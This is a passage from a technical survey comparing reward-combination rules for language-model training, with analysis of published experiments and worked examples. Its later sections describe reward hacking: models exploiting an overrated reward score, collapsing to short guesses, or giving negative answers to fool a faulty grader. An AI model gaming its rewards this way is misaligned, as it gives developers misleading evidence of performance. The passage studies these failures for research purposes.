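| Maximin | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0 | **0.20** |
| Nash product | **0.25** | 0.15 | 0 | **0.11** |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (smallest fraction) | **0.67** | 0.40 | 0 | **0.40** |

Every rule switches from a to b, which raises annotator 1's true score from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers annotator 2's from 0.5 to 0.2.

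Scale invariance does block simpler lies that only rescale an annotator's scores. If annotator 1 triples their scores, the sum switches to b, by 2.45 to 2. Under maximin, understating works instead. If annotator 1 reports only a fifth of their true scores, they appear to be the worse off under either response, so maximin picks b, which they prefer. Neither lie changes which response the Nash product or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks. Such lies are easy to tell through comparisons, because more consistent choices imply stronger preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula. To triple their scores, annotator 1 would choose b over a 68% of the time instead of 56%. But scale invariance doesn't protect against an annotator pretending to dislike a feature, because that changes the pattern of scores as well as their size.

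In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case for the sum, many annotators mildly prefer one response, and one annotator claims the strongest allowed preference for a feature that nobody actually cares about. This single lie reduces the total true score from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

They also prove that with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total score. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or never choose among more than two options. If the rule always follows annotator 1, it picks that annotator's favorite response even when the others get nothing from it and annotator 1 likes the others' favorite almost as much.

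The method gets around this limit by allowing a small incentive to lie and adding an assumption about the available policies. It estimates each annotator's weights and takes the median weight for each feature, again using the worst case within confidence sets. If three annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2. If the third annotator reports 90 instead, the median stays at 2, while the average jumps from 4 to 31. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each annotator supplies.

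The added assumption is that a policy can change each feature's average independently of the others. Responses a and b violate it, since choosing between them means trading some of one feature for more of the other. The method therefore doesn't cover the conflicts that call for a bargaining rule. It also aims to maximize the total score, and a median follows the majority on every feature, so a 20% minority would have no more protection than under a single pooled reward model.

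## Training experiments that compare the rules

To test whether the choice of rule changes a trained model's behavior, researchers have to change only the rule and keep the same reward models, starting model and training method. Several experiments nearly do this. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the differences they found are no larger than those between runs with equivalent rewards.

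### Early experiments that found no difference

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write consensus statements for people with differing opinions. They tried several welfare functions for combining people's scores. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) reports that these seemed to behave the same in practice.

Williams got a similar result with a very different setup. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each of twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. Williams fitted one reward model per principle, combined each response's scores using one of seven rules, and trained with PPO. The rules were the weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the lower-third quantile, the median, the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores, and the geometric mean. The geometric mean is the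 Nash product with zero as the disagreement point.

Williams first tested how well the combined scores predicted human choices in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. He left the disagreement penalty out of this test, and the other six rules did about equally well. In the second test, Williams trained GPT-2-medium with each rule, and GPT-4-Turbo chose between the trained models' responses. Every rule beat training on a single reward model, but the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise.

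One likely reason is that the principles are correlated. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the twelve principles are uncorrelated, a response's average score and its lowest score have a correlation of only 0.51, so the sum and the minimum would often rank responses differently. That correlation rises to 0.90 if every pair of principles has a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.97 if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Williams reports that some principles were fairly strongly correlated, though sycophancy was not.

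The judge may also have missed real differences between the rules. Using the minimum should improve a response's score on its weakest principle, perhaps while lowering its average score, but GPT-4-Turbo gave only an overall preference. Scoring the trained models on each principle separately would have been a better test. The small model may also have made the rules harder to tell apart. GPT-2-medium has about a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-2-7B, and a weak model may make mistakes that lower many scores at once, leaving few trade-offs on which the rules would differ. Human judges compared two of Williams's Llama-2-7B models with the single-reward version, but they did not compare the rules with each other.

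Williams fitted the weights in the weighted sum to human preferences, and the weight on avoiding sycophancy was negative because people tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer can correct this by hand, but Williams notes that doing so slightly lowers accuracy on the same human choices.

### Reshaping the harmlessness reward

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, report a clear gain over the plain sum. Their Inada transformation takes its name from conditions that economists place on utility functions. More bread always adds utility, for example, but each extra piece adds less. For a reward $r$ and a threshold $\tau$, the transformed reward is

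$$\mathrm{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the upper line becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$. A larger $\beta$ penalizes low scores more, and a larger $\gamma$ makes high scores matter less.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and also built their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models from it. Their baseline added the two rewards. They tried 24 settings on the harmlessness reward and chose $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these values, one more point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness when the harmlessness score is below zero, just under one point when it is slightly above zero, and a quarter of a point when it is 3.

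A Nash product would take the logarithm of both gains, but this formula leaves helpfulness linear, so doubling every helpfulness score could change which response ranks higher. The threshold of zero is also arbitrary, because comparisons between responses do not determine a reward model's zero point. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define a version that transforms both rewards, which would be closer to a Nash product, but the runs they report transform only one.

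A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two trained models' answers to test prompts. On harmlessness, it chose the new model's answer in 34% of comparisons and the baseline's in 11%, and rated the other 55% as ties, so the new model's win rate without ties was 75%. On helpfulness, the win rate was 52%, with 19% ties.

The full results can be used to check how much of this is chance. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, both lines of the formula reduce to $r - \tau$, so the transformation only adds a constant to the total reward and does not change which policy is best. Five runs in the appendix use these settings with a nonzero threshold. All win rates below exclude ties.

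| Change to the summed reward | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen transformation | 75% | 52% |
| Chosen transformation without the logarithm | 65% | 60% |
| Chosen transformation without the extra penalty | 88% | 7% |
| Add 10 | 66% | 51% |
| Add 5 | 47% | 57% |
| Add 3 | 75% | 52% |
| Add 1 | 47% | 67% |
| Subtract 5 | 67% | 53% |

Adding 3 to every response's reward produced the same two win rates as the chosen transformation. A constant can still affect training indirectly, for instance while the algorithm's estimate of the average reward adjusts. But a gain of this size from one run is weak evidence for the transformation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report a standard error of about one percentage point, which is what about 2,000 test prompts would give, so it does not seem to reflect differences between training runs.

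The logarithm itself does not clearly help. If ties count as half a win and the two measures are averaged, the version without the logarithm scores 58% and the chosen version 56.5%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that the version without the extra penalty often avoided answering questions. This is harder to explain, because that version gives harmlessness no more weight than the baseline does at any score.

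The baseline was also a weak comparison because it had learned to exploit its rewards. In one example, it added a disclaimer about medical advice to a reply about hot dog toppings.

### Multiplying two welfare scores

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a product with a sum more directly in *GTALIGN*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a table of payoffs before answering. The table estimates how well the user and the model would do under each combination of the user's next question and the model's reply. The question can be vague or detailed, and the reply can be a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer plus a question that extends the conversation. The model then looks for the combination with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs and writes its answer.

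The training reward was also a geometric mean, $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is user welfare and $L$ is what Zhu and colleagues call the model's welfare. Both are weighted sums of measures that the developer chose.

| Measure | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct format and a sound payoff table | 0 | 0.4 |

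Zhu and colleagues trained other copies on user welfare alone, on model welfare alone, and on the equally weighted sum. The product-trained model had the highest average $\sqrt{UL}$ on all four test sets, which covered difficult mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. Its lead over the best alternative on each set averaged 7.2%. This measure favors the product-trained model, which was trained to maximize it, just as the total $U + L$ favors the sum-trained model.

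| Test set | Sum-trained: user, model | Total | Product-trained: user, model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.918 | 0.417, 0.611 | 1.028 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 1.177 | 0.465, 0.753 | 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 1.416 | 0.656, 0.816 | 1.472 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 1.424 | 0.622, 0.824 | 1.446 |

The product-trained model also has a higher total than the sum-trained model on every set. If training had found the best policy for the sum, no other policy could have a higher total, apart from small differences between training and test questions. The sum-trained run must therefore have stopped well short of the highest possible total. The run trained on user welfare alone also stopped well short of its maximum, reaching 0.378 on mathematics while the product-trained model reached 0.417. The product may be easier to optimize, or its run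 may have been lucky, but these results don't show that it selects a better compromise.

A sum with different weights might have done as well as the product. The product gives a small gain in user welfare 2.1 times as much weight as an equal gain in model welfare, when both are measured from the sum-trained model's mathematics scores. User welfare includes the penalty for long reasoning, and the product-trained model used 1,638 tokens per mathematics problem, compared with 4,053 for the sum-trained model. Doubling the weight on user welfare in the sum would also favor shorter reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues tested only equal weights.

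On measures other than welfare, the product-trained model solved 49.8% of the mathematics problems and the sum-trained model solved 41.9%. On safety, the product-trained model scored 0.98 for answer quality and the sum-trained model 0.61, but a separate analysis of their behavior on the same dataset put them much closer, at 97% and 94%. The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the judgments both during training and in these evaluations. Human annotators gave the product-trained model an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the version before reinforcement learning, but they did not rate the sum-trained model.

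Zhu and colleagues also varied the weights in the two welfare scores. Four of the settings appear twice under different labels, and the two results for each differ by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. These differences give a rough idea of the noise in the measure, which ranged only from 52% to 59% across all settings.

### Nine methods with the same rewards

Lu and Jiang made the broadest comparison, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They tested five methods that combine rewards: the equally weighted sum, the dynamic reweighting of Lu, Wang and colleagues, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA, and a Lagrangian method that maximizes one reward while holding the others above set levels. They also tested four methods that combine gradients: MGDA, Nash-MTL, GradNorm and FAMO. At each training step, MGDA applies maximin and Nash-MTL applies the Nash product,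 but they did not test the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

The main experiments trained small models on mathematics problems from MATH-500, with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. A response earned the accuracy reward if its final answer was correct. It earned the clarity reward if it marked a final answer and showed steps, for example by numbering them. It earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average response so far in training.

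Lu and Jiang define interference as a reward falling from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another reward improves. They examined 30 runs, pairing each of three models with the nine methods and a tenth of their own. Accuracy suffered interference in 19 of the runs, and whether it did depended much more on the model than on the method.

| Starting model | Runs with interference |
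|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base version | 1 of 10 |

Only one Qwen3 run was affected. It used the equally weighted sum, and its accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak. Lu and Jiang found a similar pattern when they switched from REINFORCE, which has no clipping, to GRPO. The pattern also held for larger models, where accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

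To find out whether the other rewards were responsible, Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5 base model on each reward alone. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

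In the comparison, adding clarity and conciseness lowered accuracy. But the base model started at 0.02, so even 0.359 was a large improvement. The instruction-tuned version's results are more worrying because it started at 0.48 and ended lower, between 0.38 and 0.46, under every method except PAMA.

The design of the conciseness reward probably contributed. A response had to be shorter than those before it, so the standard kept rising as the model improved. A reward for staying under a fixed length would not encourage further shortening once responses were under the limit.

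Nash-MTL did no better than the other methods on the Qwen2.5 models. Lu and Jiang plot its MATH-500 accuracy without stating exact values, but their summary implies that accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak on both models and ended at 0.42 or lower on the base model. On Qwen3, Nash-MTL improved all three rewards, unlike the sum. Each result comes from one run with about 100 test problems, so each accuracy measurement has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

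The table gives exact figures for Nash-MTL on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. The figures are averages over three runs of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. The "helpfulness" reward is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1, so it conflicts with conciseness by design.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.75 | about 0.50 | 1.00 |
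| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Weighted sum, 55% on helpfulness | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |

With Nash-MTL, average helpfulness fell by about 0.13 during training, although in theory each step improves every reward. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.31, so helpfulness must have fallen sharply in at least one of them.

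Training on the equally weighted sum again did not maximize that sum. The resulting model's three scores add up to 2.31, while those of the model trained with 55% of the weight on helpfulness add up to 2.56. Conciseness is not strictly comparable, because each run measures it against its own past responses, but the gap remains without it. The model trained with unequal weights also had a higher product of helpfulness and instructions followed than the Nash-MTL model, 0.61 compared with 0.42. A developer who wants a high product might therefore do better by adjusting fixed weights than by using Nash-MTL.

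### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference with what they call a local covariance law. Let $s(y)$ be the combined score of response $y$, and let $\bar s$ be its average under the current policy $p$. One small training step with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and then rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. For small $\eta$, the new probability is approximately

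$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

The average of reward $r_m$ therefore changes by

$$\eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y) - \bar s) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

A reward $r_m$ rises when its covariance with the total reward is positive. For a weighted sum with weights $\lambda_j$, this covariance is $\sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$. Suppose the accuracy reward has a variance of 0.16, a covariance of −0.08 with conciseness and a covariance of 0.02 with clarity. With equal weights, its covariance with the total is 0.033, so accuracy rises. If conciseness has 60% of the weight and the others have 20% each, the covariance is −0.012, so accuracy falls. The covariances also change as the policy changes, so the same weights can raise a reward early in training and lower it later.

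The law identified the weakest reward on IFEval. Under the equally weighted sum, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts, far more than any other reward, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though it had a negative covariance on almost no prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law covering only one small step.

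Their programming experiment shows a more basic limit of the law. It used two equally weighted rewards, each 0 or 1, one for passing all tests and one for conciseness. A program that passes has a combined score of at least ½, and one that fails has a combined score of at most ½, so the covariance between passing and the combined score cannot be negative. The law therefore could not predict a decline in the pass rate, which fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. One possible reason is that the law treats each prompt's response probabilities as separate, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Learning to write shorter programs for some tasks can then cause failures on others.

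The law may also explain why smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which puts more weight on rewards that are far from their best score, failed to restore helpfulness on IFEval. The model had collapsed to one-token responses. When all the sampled responses are equally short, helpfulness hardly varies, so its covariance with any combined score is close to zero, and increasing the weight on helpfulness has almost no effect.

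Lu and Jiang offer a second theorem to explain why the result depends on the model. Under this theorem, training makes steady progress towards the best combined score if a certain constant is positive, but the theorem's own assumptions prevent this. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the best response and $L$ its length in tokens. The constant is positive only if $\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,\gamma$ exceeds a threshold of at least $2\sigma_{\max}$, where $\gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon\,\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{L}$. Here $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ measure how strongly and how weakly the network's parameters can affect its token scores. The theorem also assumes that no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, which keeps $\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$ below $\frac{1}{\epsilon L}$. The product is therefore at most about $\sigma_{\min}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always less than $2\sigma_{\max}$, so the difference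 between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 remains unexplained.

### COVER

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, starts with equal weights and tracks a moving average of each reward's covariance with the training signal. If this average falls below a target, COVER raises that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. It needs no separate gradients, so it takes little more compute than a weighted sum.

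The results for the Qwen2.5 base model on MATH-500, averaged over three runs, depend on the target for accuracy.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equally weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
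| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

COVER helps only when the covariance target is 0.20 or more, a level the covariance never reaches in these runs. At those targets, the method raises the accuracy weight at every step, so in effect it follows a schedule. The natural comparison is a sum with a large fixed weight on accuracy, but Lu and Jiang report fixed-weight tests only for IFEval. There, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave 0.676 for instructions followed and 0.764 for helpfulness, compared with 0.714 and 0.729 under COVER.

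A single run can be misleading, as COVER's results show. In the one run that Lu and Jiang use to compare all ten methods on this model, COVER's accuracy fell by only 0.04 from its peak. Over three runs at its default target of 0.15, the average fall was 0.165, slightly more than with the plain sum. The single-run results for Nash-MTL and the other methods could be just as far from their averages.

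In the programming experiment, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. COVER failed on a summarization task. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of the reference summary they covered fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER, even though COVER eventually gave coverage 68% of the weight. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but the standard deviation under the plain sum was 0.21.

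### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule at each step

None of these experiments applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to a language model's average scores. The closest test is in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which does not present its method, GAPO, as a bargaining rule. GAPO divides each reward's gradient by its length and then applies MGDA. This division turns each gain into a fraction of the largest possible gain, so GAPO applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, in its maximin form, to each step. With two rewards, GAPO moves in the same direction as Nash-MTL, so the experiment can't distinguish the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from the Nash rule. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculate the weights from only the last layer's gradients.

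They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on two datasets. The table gives the average scores, with helpfulness first.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33, 1.78 | 5.75, 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52, −11.77 | 9.44, −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21, 13.05 | −2.53, 13.07 |
| MGDA | 7.34, 5.94 | 10.90, 8.22 |
| GAPO | 7.48, 7.92 | 12.56, 9.82 |

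GAPO scores higher than MGDA on both rewards in both datasets, so its result ranks higher under all four rules. Like the comparison between the product and the sum in GTALIGN, this shows more successful training rather than a different choice of point on the frontier.

The single-reward runs can be used to estimate how much of the possible gain each method achieved on each reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO achieved 72% of the possible gain in helpfulness and 54% in harmlessness, while MGDA achieved 70% and 37%. The full Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would make the two percentages equal, so applying the rule at each step did not produce that outcome in the finished model.

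On HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone underestimated the best achievable helpfulness score. It reached 9.44, while GAPO reached 12.56 and also improved harmlessness. A developer who used 9.44 as the ideal score would calculate that GAPO had achieved 185% of the possible gain in helpfulness.

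## Reward hacking under each rule

The harm from reward hacking depends partly on how the developer combines the rewards, because an error in a reward model can decide the outcome under one rule but make no difference under another.

### One very large error

Suppose a model can give two honest responses to a prompt. With helpfulness listed first, response C scores (0.8, 0.8) and response D scores (1, 0.5). The disagreement point is (0, 0). All four rules pick C among the single responses. During training, the model then finds an exploit, H, which is worthless text that scores (10, 0) because the helpfulness model badly overrates it.

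Errors of this size are plausible because comparisons barely constrain the size of large score gaps. If annotators always prefer one response to another, a fitted gap of 5 points has a loss of 0.007 and a gap of 10 has a loss of 0.00005, so fitting barely distinguishes them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that learned scores can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true ones, even when they fit the comparisons perfectly.

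| Rule | Choice among single responses | Share of H when combining averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | H | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | D | 48% |
| Nash product | C | 46% |
| Maximin | C | 0% |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule switches from C to D because H raises the ideal helpfulness score from 1 to 10. C now achieves 8% of the possible gain in helpfulness, while D achieves 10%. The error in scoring H lowers harmlessness from 0.8 to 0.5 even though the rule doesn't select H. Individual monotonicity sounds desirable when a reward's options really improve, but it also applies when the improvement is a scoring error.

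The Nash product gives much less protection when it combines averages. A policy that gives H with probability $h$ and C otherwise has average scores of $(0.8 + 9.2h,\; 0.8 - 0.8h)$. Their product is largest at $h = 0.46$, so almost half the users get worthless text. H's share is 17% when H scores (2, 0), but it levels off as the error grows and is still just under 50% when H scores (1000, 0). An exponent of ¼ on helpfulness would keep H's share below 25%. Adding a third reward on which C scores 0.8 and H scores zero would keep it below a third, but would leave the Kalai-Smorodinsky share at 48%.

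A small change in scores can also remove the Nash product's resistance to reward hacking among single responses. If H scores (10, 0.1), its product is 1, compared with 0.64 for C, so the Nash rule picks H. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does too, because H now achieves 12.5% of the possible gain in harmlessness, which beats D's smallest fraction of 10%. Only maximin still picks C. Lowering both disagreement scores by 0.1 also makes the Nash rule pick H, even if H still scores (10, 0), because the products become 1.01 for H and 0.81 for C. A developer who uses a shifted logarithm to keep Nash training stable may therefore remove the protection that a zero gain provided.

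Capping the helpfulness score at 1 would fix this example under every rule, because H would then score (1, 0), which is worse than D. But to set the cap, the developer has to know roughly how high a response can score without reward hacking.

### A small error in the lowest reward

Maximin can select an exploit that slightly raises the lowest score, even if it greatly reduces another score. Suppose the honest response scores (0.8, 0.3), and an exploit of the harmlessness model scores (0.35, 0.5). If each rule must choose a single response, only maximin picks the exploit, because the exploit's lowest score is 0.35 and the honest response's is 0.3.

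How large an error it takes depends on the rule. Suppose the exploit's true harmlessness is 0.25, below that of the honest response.

| Rule | Overrating needed to select the exploit | Share of the exploit when combining averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.50 | 0% |
| Nash product | 0.44 | 14% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.44 | 42% |
| Maximin | 0.05 | 77% |

Maximin ignores any excess in rewards other than the lowest, so H could not affect it. This also makes it extremely sensitive to errors in the lowest reward. That reward is often the hardest to satisfy, and training under maximin then optimizes only that reward. To choose between maximin and the sum on safety grounds, a developer would need to know which reward model is likely to fail and by how much.

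### Valid rewards of unequal difficulty

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining rewards can ruin a model even when each reward measures something the developer wants. They pair a main reward that is hard to earn, such as one for a correct answer, with a side reward that is easy to earn, such as one for a short answer. Each reward is either 0 or 1.

Their theoretical model has three actions, one of which earns nothing. In the brevity example, the other two are a short guess and a worked solution. The guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. The solution is both short and correct with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is long, and it is correct with probability $\rho$. Let $f$ be the rule that combines the two rewards. If $f$ is symmetric, the guess's average reward exceeds the solution's by

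$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the solution is correct 91% of the time and the guess 10%. But the unweighted sum of the two rewards averages 1.10 for the guess and 1.01 for the solution, because the guess always receives the easy reward.

Li and colleagues' theorem covers every symmetric rule under which earning one reward beats earning none and earning both is at least as good as earning one. They analyze GRPO's average update, leaving out the randomness of sampling, and prove that the probability of the guess approaches 1 from any starting policy. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% probability of writing the solution and a 5% probability of writing the guess. The solution becomes more common before the guess takes over, which can make the later decline hard to predict. If the developer's true reward weights correctness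 nine to one over brevity, that reward ends near 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always writing the solution.

The guess is the best policy under the equally weighted sum, so the theorem does not describe a failure of optimization. A developer who valued brevity as much as correctness should prefer the guess. Li and colleagues count the outcome as hacking only if the solution scores higher under the true reward. If only correctness matters, the solution scores higher whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the true reward gives correctness weight $w_P$ and brevity a smaller weight $w_A$, the solution scores higher when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$.

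The theorem does not cover the minimum, which scores a response that earns one reward the same as a response that earns none, so $f(0,1) = f(0,0) = 0$. In this model, the guess and the solution then earn a reward equally often, with probability $\eta$. Li and colleagues' argument for other ties implies that training favors whichever was more common at the start. If $\eta$ is zero, no response earns a reward and the language model learns nothing.

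### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In the first test, models solved hard mathematics problems and earned a second reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after 500 training steps. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length, in tokens | Responses both short and correct |
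|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum with 90% on correctness | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Under the four combined rewards in the middle of the table, the model learned to write an answer of about nine tokens with no working. Using MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, did not change this.

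The sum and the minimum failed for different reasons. The model trained on the sum averaged a total of 1.21 across the two rewards, compared with 1.14 for the model in the last row, so training did succeed in raising the sum. The minimum is high only when a response is both short and correct. The model in the last row produced such responses 33% of the time, but the model trained on the minimum did so only 21% of the time, so its training stopped at a policy that was poor even when judged by the minimum.

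A likely reason is that the model had almost nothing to learn from under the minimum at first. Before training, 0.3% of responses were both short and correct, so at most about 2% of groups of eight would contain one. Guessing briefly is the quickest way to produce more short, correct responses, but a model that always guesses never samples the 175-token solutions that would do better.

On 0/1 rewards, this result applies to three of the four rules. With a disagreement point of (0, 0) and an ideal point of (1, 1), the lowest score, the product of the scores and the smallest fraction of the possible gain all equal 1 if a response earns both rewards and 0 otherwise. Per-response training is therefore identical under maximin, the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so the other two fail in the same way as maximin. Li and colleagues do not draw this connection. Raising the scores to positive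 powers doesn't help, because 0 and 1 stay the same.

Nor does a lower disagreement point rescue the Nash product. With a shift of $c$, its logarithm is

$$\log(R_1 + c) + \log(R_2 + c) = 2\log c + (R_1 + R_2)\,\log\frac{1+c}{c}$$

For a single response with 0/1 rewards, the Nash product equals the minimum reward, so a developer who uses it is training on the minimum. Adding the same positive constant to each reward and taking the logarithm of the product gives the equally weighted sum, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. GRPO cancels both changes, so the developer is then training on the sum.

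Li and colleagues also observe that the log-sigmoid rule from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which is meant to require good scores on every reward, reduces to the sum on 0/1 rewards. Its runs therefore serve as repeats of the sum's runs. Across the four Qwen comparisons, accuracy in the paired runs differed by at most 0.007, so chance is unlikely to explain the much larger gaps in the table.

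### Paying for negative answers

The second test used a useless reward that imitated a faulty grader. It gave credit for any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. On Qwen3-4B, the sum-trained model always gave a negative answer, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041.

The minimum did almost as badly, with 76% negative answers and a pass@4 of 0.051. On 95% of problems, a correct answer earned no more than a wrong one, so training on those problems could not discourage a habit learned on the other 5%. Qwen3-1.7B trained with the minimum did not learn the exploit, but it reached only 0.387, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone.

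No one has tested rules that combine averages here, but the finished models give an idea of what those rules would choose. Suppose a developer mixes answers from the sum-trained Qwen3-4B with answers from the model trained with Li and colleagues' method, which solved 51% of problems per attempt. If gains are measured from the starting model, the Nash rule would take 47% of answers from the sum-trained model, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule 48%, maximin 30% and the sum 100%. These shares are close to those for H, except under maximin, which now has to raise the worthless reward because it is the lower of the two.

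The minimum did not always fail. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models to give correct answers in under 128 tokens, using problems of which the models could already solve about half. The minimum kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 on both models, while the sum collapsed on the smaller one. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.77. Short correct answers were probably common enough from the start to guide training. But with the reward for negative answers, the minimum collapsed on both models.

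Larger models were also vulnerable, and the failure can come late in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the sum of the correctness reward and the reward for negative answers, matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone for most of the run. Its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 with correctness alone.

### Why smaller weights and later corrections failed

Reducing the weight of the side reward for negative answers worked on Qwen3-4B, where giving 90% of the weight to correctness kept pass@4 at 0.616. On Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues tried weights on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost nothing but negative answers.

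GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain this. In a group of eight with no correct response and one that earns the side reward, that response has an advantage of 2.65 whether the side reward's weight is 0.1 or 0.9. Hard problems produce many such groups. In Li and colleagues' model, training without the division favors the worked solution whenever the ratio of the side weight to the main weight is below $\rho$. Their experiments without the division also collapsed, but they used only equal weights, so a small side weight might still work.

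A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help at either strength tested. The model still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and hardly learned anything with a coefficient of 1.

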